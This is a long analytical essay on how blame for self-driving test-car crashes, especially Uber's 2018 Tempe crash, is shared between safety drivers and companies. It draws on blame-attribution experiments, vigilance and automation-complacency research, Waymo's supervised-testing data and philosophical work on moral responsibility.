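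*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a study of medical AI, helps separate blame for operators from blame for managers. Its two experiments, with 780 people in total, used a scenario in which an AI system wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority and the patient dies. Depending on the version, a nurse had to approve each decision, stepped in only when necessary, as a safety driver does, or had no part once the system was running. Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first two versions and far less in the third.

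The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had designed the arrangement. In the bad versions, the system did not reliably respond to the considerations that mattered morally, or nobody responsible for it properly understood what it could do. People who learned this blamed the IT staff and the hospital's board more, but blamed the nurse just as much. If people judge test cars the same way, evidence of a company's failings will make them blame the company more without making them blame the safety driver less.

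### Why the person attracts blame

Meier and colleagues' explanation, that people blame those who break norms, fits safety drivers well. Most people know that someone whose job is to watch the road should not look at a phone. But few know how well software should track a pedestrian, so they may not recognise its failure as breaking a norm.

Another explanation is that people can easily imagine a human acting differently. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that observers blame a person more merely because the person could have taken control. *The Illusion of Control*, a summary from the American Council on Science and Health, describes one of the team's surveys, in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. If the car had a manual mode, as a safety driver's car always does, participants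 saw the person as more of a cause and thought more about what that person could have done.

The same habit of thought can lead people to blame the manufacturer of a driverless car for a crash that another road user caused. They notice that the car's occupant had no control, and imagine that a human driver would have avoided the crash.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation, that people see the machine as following orders. In four studies with about 1,800 people, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't make clear which member was at fault. Participants gave a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined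 being that employee. Statistically, the difference was explained by how much autonomy they thought the teammate had, not by their beliefs about whether an AI has a mind.

Here the human's rating rises, whereas in Awad and Levine's first study only the machine's rating fell. The setting may explain the difference, since a loan officer and an AI do the same job, while a safety driver checks a machine's work. How the question is asked can also matter. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports on experiments about AI systems that seem human. Participants gave the company less blame when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

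### Which version of Elish's claim survives

The experiments do not support the idea, which Elish's metaphor can suggest, that the public blames the operator and excuses the company. Kate's employer scored between 52 and 59 when it had told her to watch the road, and people readily blame manufacturers when nobody is supervising the car.

The evidence better supports a more modest version, that people still heavily blame a person who could in principle have stepped in, even if they accept that the person was in a poor position to act or learn that others designed the system badly. The Delft and hospital experiments both suggest this. Some evidence also suggests that a human backup reduces the blame on the machine, though the effect nearly vanished in the one nationally representative sample and Meier and colleagues did not find it. But in most of these experiments little blame shifts from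 the machine to the person, who is just not blamed any less for having had less control.

### From invented stories to real cases

Awad and Levine predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers, and suggested that federal rules might have to set safety standards instead. Ratings on a slider are limited evidence for these conclusions. Jurors listen to both sides for days, receive instructions on the law and have to agree with one another. In a criminal trial, they decide whether conduct fell below a legal standard rather than rating blame out of 100. Awad and Levine acknowledge that their participants knew the crashes were hypothetical, and that real reports contain emotional details and come with other people's opinions.

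Another difference is that participants get all the facts at once, whereas after the Tempe crash the public saw the video of the driver long before the NTSB's findings about Uber. If an experiment presented the facts in that order, the gap in blame between driver and company might well grow.

These studies are even weaker evidence of how prosecutors assign blame. Prosecutors choose whom to charge partly according to what they can prove, and none of the experiments had prosecutors make that choice.

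Most of the driving vignettes are also about private motorists. People may judge an employee more gently, because the company chose the car, the route and the length of the shift, or more harshly, because the company pays the employee to watch the road. Kate was a paid test driver, but the Nevada researchers did not compare her with an ordinary owner.

The closest evidence from people who might do such a job is a small Japanese survey, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026). Yamazoe and Yamaguchi told 34 staff at one fire station that the crew of a self-driving ambulance would not need to touch the wheel or pedals, then asked who would be mainly responsible if it crashed. For ordinary journeys, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency runs, 19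 chose the crew. One respondent wrote that the risk of being blamed for the system's crashes would put them off using automated driving at all.

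## Whether a person can reliably supervise a self-driving car

In most vignettes about shared driving, the backup driver could have prevented the death by paying attention. Real safety drivers have to pay attention for hours while the car drives well, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at this.

### Why attention falls when little happens

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airmen watching radar screens were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory test that came out of this work. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more gradually, a decline psychologists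 call the vigilance decrement.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes an observer's sensitivity from the observer's criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell a target from everything else:

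d′ = (average impression from targets − average impression from non-targets) ÷ spread of the impressions

The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a target. A safety driver with reduced sensitivity would see a pedestrian less clearly, while one with a stricter criterion might see the pedestrian clearly but take longer to decide that the car had made a mistake. Experiments in the 1960s produced evidence for both. The recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite point to a stricter criterion and to lapses, when the person briefly stops attending at all. If those studies are right, keeping a driver's eyes on the road solves only part of the problem.

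A city street is much busier than Mackworth's clock, and the traffic may help keep a driver alert. But the event that matters most, a software mistake, can be as rare as a double jump. Monotony can also tire a driver quickly. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) relied on monotony to tire 20 participants in Ford's driving simulator. The researchers expected, based on earlier studies, to see signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do.

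Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. A road test does not require perfect attention, though. If a driver's mind wanders for a tenth of the shift and the software fails at random moments, nine in ten failures will still occur while the driver is watching. The harder problem is that drivers' lapses may grow longer as the car improves.

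### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't. The operator then has to handle the most difficult situations with the least practice, and physical skills fade with disuse. Operators in some plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas a safety driver may have two seconds.

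Drivers lose practice in a similar way. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automatic steering breaks this link, and cites an experiment in which drivers who had just taken over from it swerved further and came closer to hitting an obstacle. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that people supervising a car with their hands off the wheel also look less at the centre of the road and at the places where hazards appear.

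Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance experiments that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that alarms should do it instead. This is too strong, since Mackworth's observers still detected some double jumps into the second hour. Bainbridge also argued that a person cannot check a computer that decides faster and better than people do. This argument applies less to test cars, because their software is unfinished and a competent driver can often tell that a car is driving badly without following its calculations.

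Bainbridge wrote that if a failure leaves only a few seconds to respond, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Self-driving tests expose the public to failures this fast and rely on a person to respond.

### What happens as the car improves

In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB cites research showing that people detect an automated system's failures less reliably when it rarely fails. Investigators and researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, plane crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. Uber gave its safety drivers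 a competing task when it assigned them the second operator's job of logging events.

Suppose a safety driver supervises 500 miles of automated driving a week, which is 25 hours at an average of 20 mph. The car needs help at random, on average once every 1,000 miles at first and once every 50,000 miles after a year of development.

| | Once in 1,000 miles | Once in 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a failure | 2 weeks | 100 weeks |
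| Hours of watching per failure | 50 | 2,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a week | 39% | 1% |

The driver of the first car has recently had to step in. Most drivers of the second car would go a whole year without a failure, and over that year a driver who only half-watched would have the same record as one who never looked away.

The danger to the public depends on how often the car fails and how often the driver misses the failure. If the driver misses 1 failure in 100 with the first car but half of them with the second, the results are identical:

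1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 uncaught failure per 100,000 miles

1/50,000 × 1/2 = 1 uncaught failure per 100,000 miles

In this case, complacency cancels out a fifty-fold improvement in the software, but the case is extreme. If the driver had missed more than 1 in 50 of the first car's failures, the second car's test would have been safer even with a driver who slept through every shift. A better car therefore usually makes a test safer, but the safety driver contributes less to that safety as the car improves.

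### Drivers who looked and still crashed

People supervising a self-driving car can crash even while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a car that drove itself almost faultlessly in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

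With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent. Each driver also faced only one surprise, on a track, after half an hour in the car. Safety drivers, by contrast, train for weeks and spend months watching the same system. Longer experience could teach them the software's weaknesses, or make them complacent if they seldom see it fail.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had not understood that they needed to act. They saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, Ljung Aust (2020), a researcher at Volvo Cars, compared the trust ratings of those who crashed with those of the other 55 drivers. Only drivers with high trust in the car crashed. They generally reacted later than the others, and some never touched the wheel. A rule requiring hands on the wheel did not change how drivers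 responded. This casts doubt on how much Uber gained by telling its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering near the wheel.

Measured reaction times show that such a delay leaves a driver little time to respond. Researchers distinguish takeover time, how long a driver takes to respond, from the time budget, how long the situation allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews the experiments on both. Many of them measure from the moment the driver receives an alert, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice that something is wrong when the software misjudges a pedestrian and gives no alert.

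*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctioning automation, concluded that people are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise a malfunction for themselves. It put the upper limit of drivers' steering reaction time at 1.74 seconds and recommended that the car warn them at least that long before a bend it might not handle. A car at 45 mph travels 35 metres in that time.

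Researchers know less about how these influences combine. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that prolonged passive monitoring slows takeovers and raises the risk of a crash when automation fails. But it reports that there is still limited evidence linking takeover performance to the type of distraction, the road situation and the driver's mental and physical state.

### Professional safety drivers at work

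Few researchers have studied people who do this job for a living. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, observed all eight safety drivers of a small shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden. They were professional bus drivers, most with long experience, whose employer had chosen them for their good health and dedication. The shuttles ran at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb.

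The researchers fitted the drivers with eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift. They decided beforehand where a driver needed to look at each of several bus stops, junctions and crossings. The drivers failed to look left in 21 percent of the cases where they needed to, right in 38 percent and behind in 58 percent. They spent 3 percent of the time looking at their phones, mostly at one bus stop, though some of their work tasks were on the phone.

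Tiredness does not seem to explain the missed glances. The drivers divided their gaze almost the same way in both hours. Over two months of normal work, they slept less than six hours before 27 percent of shifts, but rated themselves sleepy at the start or end of only about 1 percent. Ahlström and colleagues think the drivers may have come to rely on the shuttle, which had been running for over a year.

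Drivers may have noticed hazards in their peripheral vision without looking directly at them, and the eye tracker could not show what they had understood. Nothing went wrong while drivers wore the eye-tracking glasses, but staff reported that at other times shuttles had run red lights and hit obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, so drivers had sometimes failed to step in. The researchers call their results a best case. A shuttle moving at 13 km/h covers about 6 metres in 1.74 seconds, so its drivers have time for delays that would be fatal at 45 mph.

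### What the countermeasures achieve

Cameras that track a driver's gaze and sound an alert are the most direct remedy for looking away. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a system that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Such a system would have detected the Tempe driver's longer glances. In the track experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28 percent still crashed.

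Better software may detect some of the remaining risk. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the track drivers to develop an algorithm that predicts who will crash, and identified three patterns in drivers' behavior before the obstacle appeared that helped predict a crash. Commercial cameras may also need adjusting for professionals. In *Different Drivers, Different Signals*, Goncalves reports that manufacturers calibrate most systems on the general public, while drivers with emergency-response training show distraction and fatigue through different eye movements. Safety drivers may not resemble either group.

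Uber also put a second person back in each car. If one person misses 28 percent of failures and a second independently misses the same share, both will miss only about 8 percent (0.28 × 0.28). But two people who have watched the same car drive well for months are likely to trust it in the same situations, and each may rely on the other to be watching, so the real figure is probably between 8 and 28 percent. A more certain benefit is that the second person takes over the tablet, which leaves the driver with one job. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the cameras began to address Uber's poor oversight, but that conclusion was not based on measuring what drivers then noticed or missed.

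There is better experimental evidence for breaks than for shorter shifts. Besides Mackworth's results, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. In Linköping, the drivers' sleepiness rose during each hour of driving but was not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first, which suggests that their breaks worked. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day and required a break after 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited driving to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 hours. That is still four times the half hour in which Mackworth's observers showed their steepest decline. The new limits would not have helped in Tempe, because the driver was well within them and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

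*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme for the company's safety drivers. Such programmes can include education, flexible schedules, real-time alertness checks and extra tasks to keep drivers engaged. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Doing the same in a car would interrupt the monotony and keep drivers' skills fresh.

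Training has a mixed record. Uber's new programme included 30 hours of instruction on emergency manoeuvres, distraction and the system's limits. One researcher reported at a 1961 symposium on vigilance that practice can improve detection, but explaining the system's limits did not prevent the crashes on the test track. Training probably works better if drivers experience failures rather than just hear about them. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Less trust may be desirable in a test car, although a company can stage failures safely only in a simulator or on a closed course.

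The most dependable measures don't require the driver to pay closer attention. Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With a reaction time of 1.74 seconds and the braking that Tempe police measured, this reduces the stopping distance from about 57 metres to 26. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second pause from its own system. It told the NTSB that this had not increased false alarms at the lower speed.

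Some researchers would reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine intervenes if the person is distracted. De Winter, at Delft University of Technology, worked on a simulator study with 91 participants that included cars of this kind. This arrangement could suit cars on sale, but a company testing an automated driving system needs to let the system drive.

### The record of supervised testing

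Waymo's supervised test cars crashed less often than the experiments on human supervision would suggest, according to the most detailed published record. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all at Waymo, reported every contact between the company's cars and anything else during 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020. They listed 18 actual contacts, one involving a driverless car and none likely to cause severe injury. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car.

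For each time a safety driver took over, Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the car had kept driving itself. In 29 cases, the simulated car touched another road user. Safety drivers therefore prevented 29 of the 46 contacts that would otherwise have occurred in supervised driving, or 63 percent. But they could have done little about most of the rear-end collisions. Without those, at most four actual contacts remain, and the drivers prevented at least 29 of 33, or 88 percent. The fairest figure is probably between the two, because a test car that brakes for no good reason can cause a rear-end collision that its driver might have prevented.

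Those 29 takeovers work out to one per 210,000 miles, or about one every eight years for a driver covering 500 miles a week. Waymo's drivers may have managed them partly because they also took over for many other reasons. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, so there must have been over 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. The drivers therefore intervened several times a week, and although this usually turned out not to matter, it may have kept them alert and in practice.

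Waymo produced the figures with its own simulator and its own models of how other people would have reacted, and it acknowledges that future models might give different results. The figures cover one company's cars in a mapped area with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and exclude heavy rain and dust storms. They also cover too few miles to estimate the death rate well. A fleet that drives 6.1 million miles without killing anyone could still have a true rate as high as one death per 2 million miles, which is far worse than ordinary traffic.

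Other companies' supervised cars have done worse, including Avride's, which had a series of crashes in Texas. A good record may therefore reflect good software, careful drivers or both, and the number of crashes alone is not enough to tell which. If a driver misses the car's mistake but a pedestrian steps back or another motorist brakes, no contact occurs and the miss does not appear in Waymo's figures. Waymo could look for such cases by reviewing cabin footage from the moments when its cars drove badly, but its paper counts only the takeovers drivers made, not others they should have made.

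## How much blame a safety driver deserves

People who supervise a reliable machine miss some of its failures however hard they try, and a fair judgement of a safety driver has to allow for that. It also has to consider whether the driver was trying. Rafaela Vasquez spent nearly 11 minutes of her last drive in Tempe looking down at the bottom of the centre console, so it is hard to say she was trying to monitor the car during that time.

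The case for blaming her less and Uber more goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only so far as they had control over it and others could reasonably expect them to foresee and avoid it.
2. Long hours of passive monitoring predictably wear down attention, even in people who want to do the job well.
3. Uber knew this or should have known it, and it removed other protections that could have made up for a driver's lapses.
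4. So Vasquez deserves less blame than she received, and Uber deserves more.

The argument's two weakest points are that the general effects of monitoring on people may not explain what Vasquez did, and that Uber's failings don't automatically make hers less serious.

### Whether the driver had a real chance

In Porter and colleagues' account, others can fairly ask a person to explain a harm if that person helped cause it and meets the conditions of choice and foresight. The person deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other.

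A safety driver's duty comes with the job, so it matters whether a person can do it. Porter and colleagues suggest that a fair role is clearly described, suits its context, lies within the person's abilities and doesn't clash with their other duties. They give instant takeover of a self-driving car as an example of an unrealistic demand. Uber's job was doubtful by this standard because it required drivers to watch the road for hours and also to look away from it to use a tablet. But Uber also banned drivers from using their phones during a drive. That rule was much easier to follow because it took no unusual power of attention, and Vasquez knew about it.

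Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that the law may blame the user of a self-driving car for failing to intervene only if the user had a real chance to prevent the crash. Drawing on the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, they reason that a state must tell the truth about the people it condemns, so it defames someone if it convicts them of causing a death through inattention when attention would not have helped. They also doubt that an idle user could stay alert for a crash that might come once in 2 million kilometres.

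This gives safety drivers limited protection, because Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin were writing about finished cars that drive at least as safely as the average person. They find a duty to intervene more attractive as a temporary arrangement while the technology develops, which is when tests take place, and they consider it legitimate as long as it reduces accidents.

A duty can still be worth imposing even if some people who fail to meet it are blameless. If safety drivers catch nine in ten failures, the public is much better off, and the driver who misses the tenth may have been doing the job as well as anyone could.

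Vasquez probably had a real chance to avoid hitting Elaine Herzberg, since an attentive driver would have had about two seconds or more to respond. So the objection from defamation does not clear Vasquez, though it would be decisive for a driver who had half a second.

### Drifting attention and chosen distraction

The NTSB described the safety driver's conduct in two ways that seem to conflict. It called her longest glance, which lasted 26.5 seconds, "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which suggests that she chose to look away. On the next page, it concluded that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency", which suggests that the job caused it.

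Both descriptions can be true. The board cites a NASA report that traces complacency to an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working properly. A driver who assumes this may drift into a daydream without noticing, or may decide there is time to look at a phone. Nobody decides to daydream, and resolving to concentrate does little to prevent it. But looking at a phone is a decision, and it remains the driver's decision even if complacency explains why it seemed safe enough. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, asked why anyone would behave as Vasquez did, and pointed to the 73 times she had completed the route without trouble. A record like that can explain why someone takes a risk without excusing it, just as driving home drunk 73 times without crashing would not excuse doing it again.

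The timing makes it harder to blame boredom. Vasquez put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the television programme started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The monotony of that drive cannot have caused choices she made before it. Months of earlier drives could have taught her to expect that nothing would happen, but that would mean she misjudged the risk, which is different from being unable to stay attentive.

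Monitoring also doesn't seem to make most professionals look away this much. The Swedish shuttle drivers looked at their phones 3 percent of the time, while Vasquez spent about a third of her drive looking down. The comparison is rough, since the shuttle drivers knew that researchers were recording their eyes and drove a much slower vehicle. But Uber had caught other drivers breaking its phone rule.

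The predictability of phone use still matters a good deal, but mostly as a reason to blame Uber. The company employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, so it could be nearly certain that some would use their phones, even though each of them was able not to. Similarly, a shop can expect some theft every year and has reason to lock the till, but each thief is still to blame.

All this changes if Vasquez's lawyers were right that she was only listening to the programme and was looking down at work messages on Slack. Her employer would then have been making two demands that nobody could meet at the same time, which would count strongly in her favour under Porter and colleagues' test of a fair role. That conflict would not excuse everything, since her longest glance lasted five times as long as her lawyers said Uber allowed.

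### What Uber knew and could have done

Uber cannot easily claim that it never thought about drivers' attention. It told investigators that its rule that drivers hover their hands and feet over the controls was partly meant to keep them alert, and it knew from its own footage that some drivers used phones.

Checking more often would have taken little time. The NTSB counted 16 supervisors in Tempe, or one for every 16 drivers. A supervisor who watched ten minutes of each driver's footage a week would have needed less than three hours. Vasquez looked down so often that ten minutes from a similar trip would have revealed the problem. Nobody knows whether her earlier trips were similar, because there is no sign that anyone at Uber watched the footage. The board pointed out that regular reviews could also have helped Uber coach its drivers, which would have let it manage wandering attention instead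 of only punishing it.

The danger on the road was also well known. Landsberg would not call the crash an accident because he thought everything about it was predictable except the time and place. He cited an NTSB study that found that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent happen between junctions. Uber had built software that did not account for pedestrians crossing between junctions, where most pedestrian deaths happen. It had then switched off Volvo's emergency braking and left one person to make up for both.

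Uber later simulated the crash using its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. In the simulation, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers already knew which failure to fix, so the result doesn't prove that they should have foreseen the crash. But one of the main changes was to keep a record of an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it, which is a basic requirement for predicting where anything will go next.

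The claim that Uber should have known the risk is therefore well supported. It is less certain how much its managers actually understood, which would matter in deciding whether they were reckless or only careless. A company can deserve moral blame even for decisions that fall short of a crime.

### Tracing blame to earlier choices

Vasquez had accepted pay and training to watch the road, so when she failed to watch it, she broke a promise that a taxi passenger never makes. Even if the job had made her unable to pay attention by the time Herzberg stepped into the road, a critic could reply that she was responsible for getting into that state.

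Philosophers call this move "tracing". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain it with the example of a drunk driver. The driver may be too incapacitated to avoid a crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Tracing depends on what the driver knew and chose beforehand.

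Taking a job as a safety driver is hard to count as that earlier choice. A new recruit has little reason to know how quickly people's attention declines when they monitor a reliable machine, and Uber added advanced training on distraction only after the crash. Paying drivers to try harder doesn't enable them to sustain attention beyond what people are capable of. If taking the job were enough, every safety driver would be to blame for every lapse, however long the shift or bad the equipment.

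Putting a phone within view is a much better candidate. Vasquez did this shortly before setting off, when she was clear-headed and knew the rule. If she did it to watch a programme, her failure to see Herzberg traces back to that choice much as the drunk driver's crash traces back to the decision to drink.

Tracing can also place responsibility on someone other than the person at the controls. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has failed, responsibility can pass to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such a check possible.

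Uber's drivers inspected their cars before each shift, but they had no way to check the rules that suppressed braking. If Vasquez's lawyers were right that Uber had told drivers Volvo's safety systems would stay on, even a driver who checked the car carefully would have wrongly believed that its main backup was on, and Uber would be to blame for that mistake.

### Control without understanding

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed these ideas to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Its supporters want humans to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. The two philosophers argue that having a person present, or even able to affect the outcome, is not enough, because that person might have too little information, time or psychological capacity to respond. They set two necessary conditions for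 meaningful human control, which they also apply to self-driving cars.

They call one condition "tracking", which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers discovered that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's software had a similar weakness. It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road only if the pedestrian was at a crosswalk, though the reason for braking, that a person is about to be in the way, is the same everywhere.

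The other tracing condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for it, so it is outside meaningful human control.

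The Tempe test closely resembles this. Uber's engineers knew the car would hold back its brakes in an emergency and relied on the driver to act. Vasquez knew intervening was her job but behaved as if the car could manage without her. Although a human sat at the wheel with working pedals, the car was arguably not under meaningful human control.

Uber's managers deserve blame because they could have told drivers about the limits of the braking and checked whether drivers were compensating for them. Their failure to do so reduces Vasquez's responsibility for the death more than her responsibility for looking away. She could not have predicted how the software would fail, but she didn't need to understand it to know that she should watch the road.

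The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a child who robs a bank under an adult's direction. The child does most of the work, but the adult started and supervises the robbery and is the one to blame. A self-driving car likewise pursues goals that people have set, and people can stop it, so Nyholm sees a collaboration in which the humans are responsible. Deciding which humans are responsible is harder, and Nyholm suggests asking who can take over or stop the car, who is best placed to watch it, whose preferences it follows and who understands how it works.

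In an Uber test car, the driver could stop the car and had the best view of the road, while Uber had set the driving style, understood the software and could change it. These facts support blaming the driver for failing to watch and Uber for the risks in the car's driving that made watching necessary, but they do not determine how much blame each deserves.

One critic replies that a machine under supervision isn't a collaborator, and that the usual rules for people who use tools are enough. Accepting this view would make little difference in the Tempe case, where Uber was using the car to develop its software and Vasquez to keep the car safe. Another reply is that Nyholm's approach has problems when the people involved don't share a project, such as a car's owner and its manufacturer. Safety drivers and their employers do share one, so the approach suits them better than it suits the owners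 of assisted cars.

### Blame is not a fixed amount

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on that person, the outcome and the relationship between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. On this view, there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide up, so the blame a driver deserves for a crash doesn't have to come off the company's share, although people often assume it does. If two people hold a victim's arms and legs while a third robs him, a fourth robber joining in doesn't make the others less guilty.

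Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Vasquez's inattention meets this definition. So does Uber's decision to run the test without Volvo's emergency braking, assuming the brakes would have worked as Volvo's simulation suggests. The person behind either cause can deserve blame even if it wasn't the main one.

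Compensation is different, because the law treats a family's loss as limited, and money from one party can reduce what another has to pay. That may be one reason people think of blame as something to divide.

The driver and the company can therefore both be guilty, which is a problem for the argument against blaming Vasquez. Uber's failings reduce her blame only if they made it harder for her to do her job or to see why it mattered. Removing the second operator did both. Switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking made her lapse more likely to kill someone but no harder to avoid. That adds to Uber's blame but doesn't reduce hers, unless Uber had led her to believe the system was on.

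People's tendency to treat blame as a fixed amount helps explain how a moral crumple zone works. Once they have found a driver who plainly did wrong, they may feel that they have accounted for the death and stop looking for anyone else at fault. Without that tendency, convicting the driver would not protect the company.

### Four variations on the crash

Suppose a driver in Vasquez's seat had been watching the road, seen Herzberg, waited for the car to slow down, and then braked half a second too late to stop. With the speed and braking that Tempe police measured, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph, which could easily have killed her. This driver would deserve almost no blame, if any, because Uber had told its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and half a second is well within the normal variation in people's reaction times. Uber would deserve as much blame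 as it does in the real case. If prosecutors had charged only this driver, the case would have been a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

Suppose the driver was looking at a phone, but the pedestrian ran out from behind a parked van one second before impact. An attentive driver would have needed most of that second to reach the brake. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a man sees a child drowning and decides not to help, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He deserves blame for not trying, but it is hard to hold him responsible for the death. Likewise, the distracted driver deserves blame for neglecting the job. Convicting this driver of causing the death would be the kind of official falsehood that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to.

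A third driver looks down as often as Vasquez did on the same road, but nobody is crossing. This driver probably finishes the shift. Uber dismissed or retrained the drivers it caught using phones, while Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. Philosophers call this "moral luck", because people judge Vasquez and the third driver differently for something neither controlled.

Thomas Nagel argued that luck makes a moral difference once a driver is at fault. In his view, a careful driver who kills a child will feel terrible but has no reason for self-reproach, while a careless driver who kills a child is far more to blame than one who hits nobody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no clear line separates careful drivers from careless ones, and that no driver is entirely without fault because every driver knowingly puts others at some risk. They think it absurd that luck should make no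 difference if a driver is faultless but a great difference if the driver is slightly at fault.

Their reply works against a sudden jump in blame, but Nagel's supporters could avoid one by saying that the outcome matters in proportion to the fault. A tiny fault that led to a death would then deserve only a little more blame than a tiny fault that did not. A better reason to doubt moral luck is that premise 1 ties blame to control, and two drivers who made the same choices with the same knowledge had the same control. The outcome changes what they owe to other people. Vasquez owed Herzberg's family an explanation and an apology, which a driver who hit nobody would not owe. The law may also have practical reasons to punish conduct more when it causes harm, since a death is easier to prove than a risk.

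If luck doesn't affect how much blame people deserve, Vasquez deserved no more than any equally distracted colleague. In that case, she probably received too much blame and her colleagues too little. Uber was also unlucky, since its supervision was just as poor the day before the crash. By the same reasoning, any company that tests cars as carelessly without killing anyone deserves as much blame as Uber does.

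In the last variation, Uber already has the gaze alerts and supervisor reports that it introduced after the crash. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance came about 23 minutes before the crash, so she would have received a warning and her supervisor would have had time to call her in. If she had ignored the alerts, she would have deserved more blame, because she could no longer have drifted into the habit of looking away without noticing. Uber would have deserved less, provided that the supervisor acted.

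The lack of such a system is only a modest excuse for Vasquez. An employee who breaks a safety rule because nobody is checking could still have followed it. But besides catching offenders, alerts interrupt people who have stopped noticing what they are doing, and Uber gave its drivers no such alerts.

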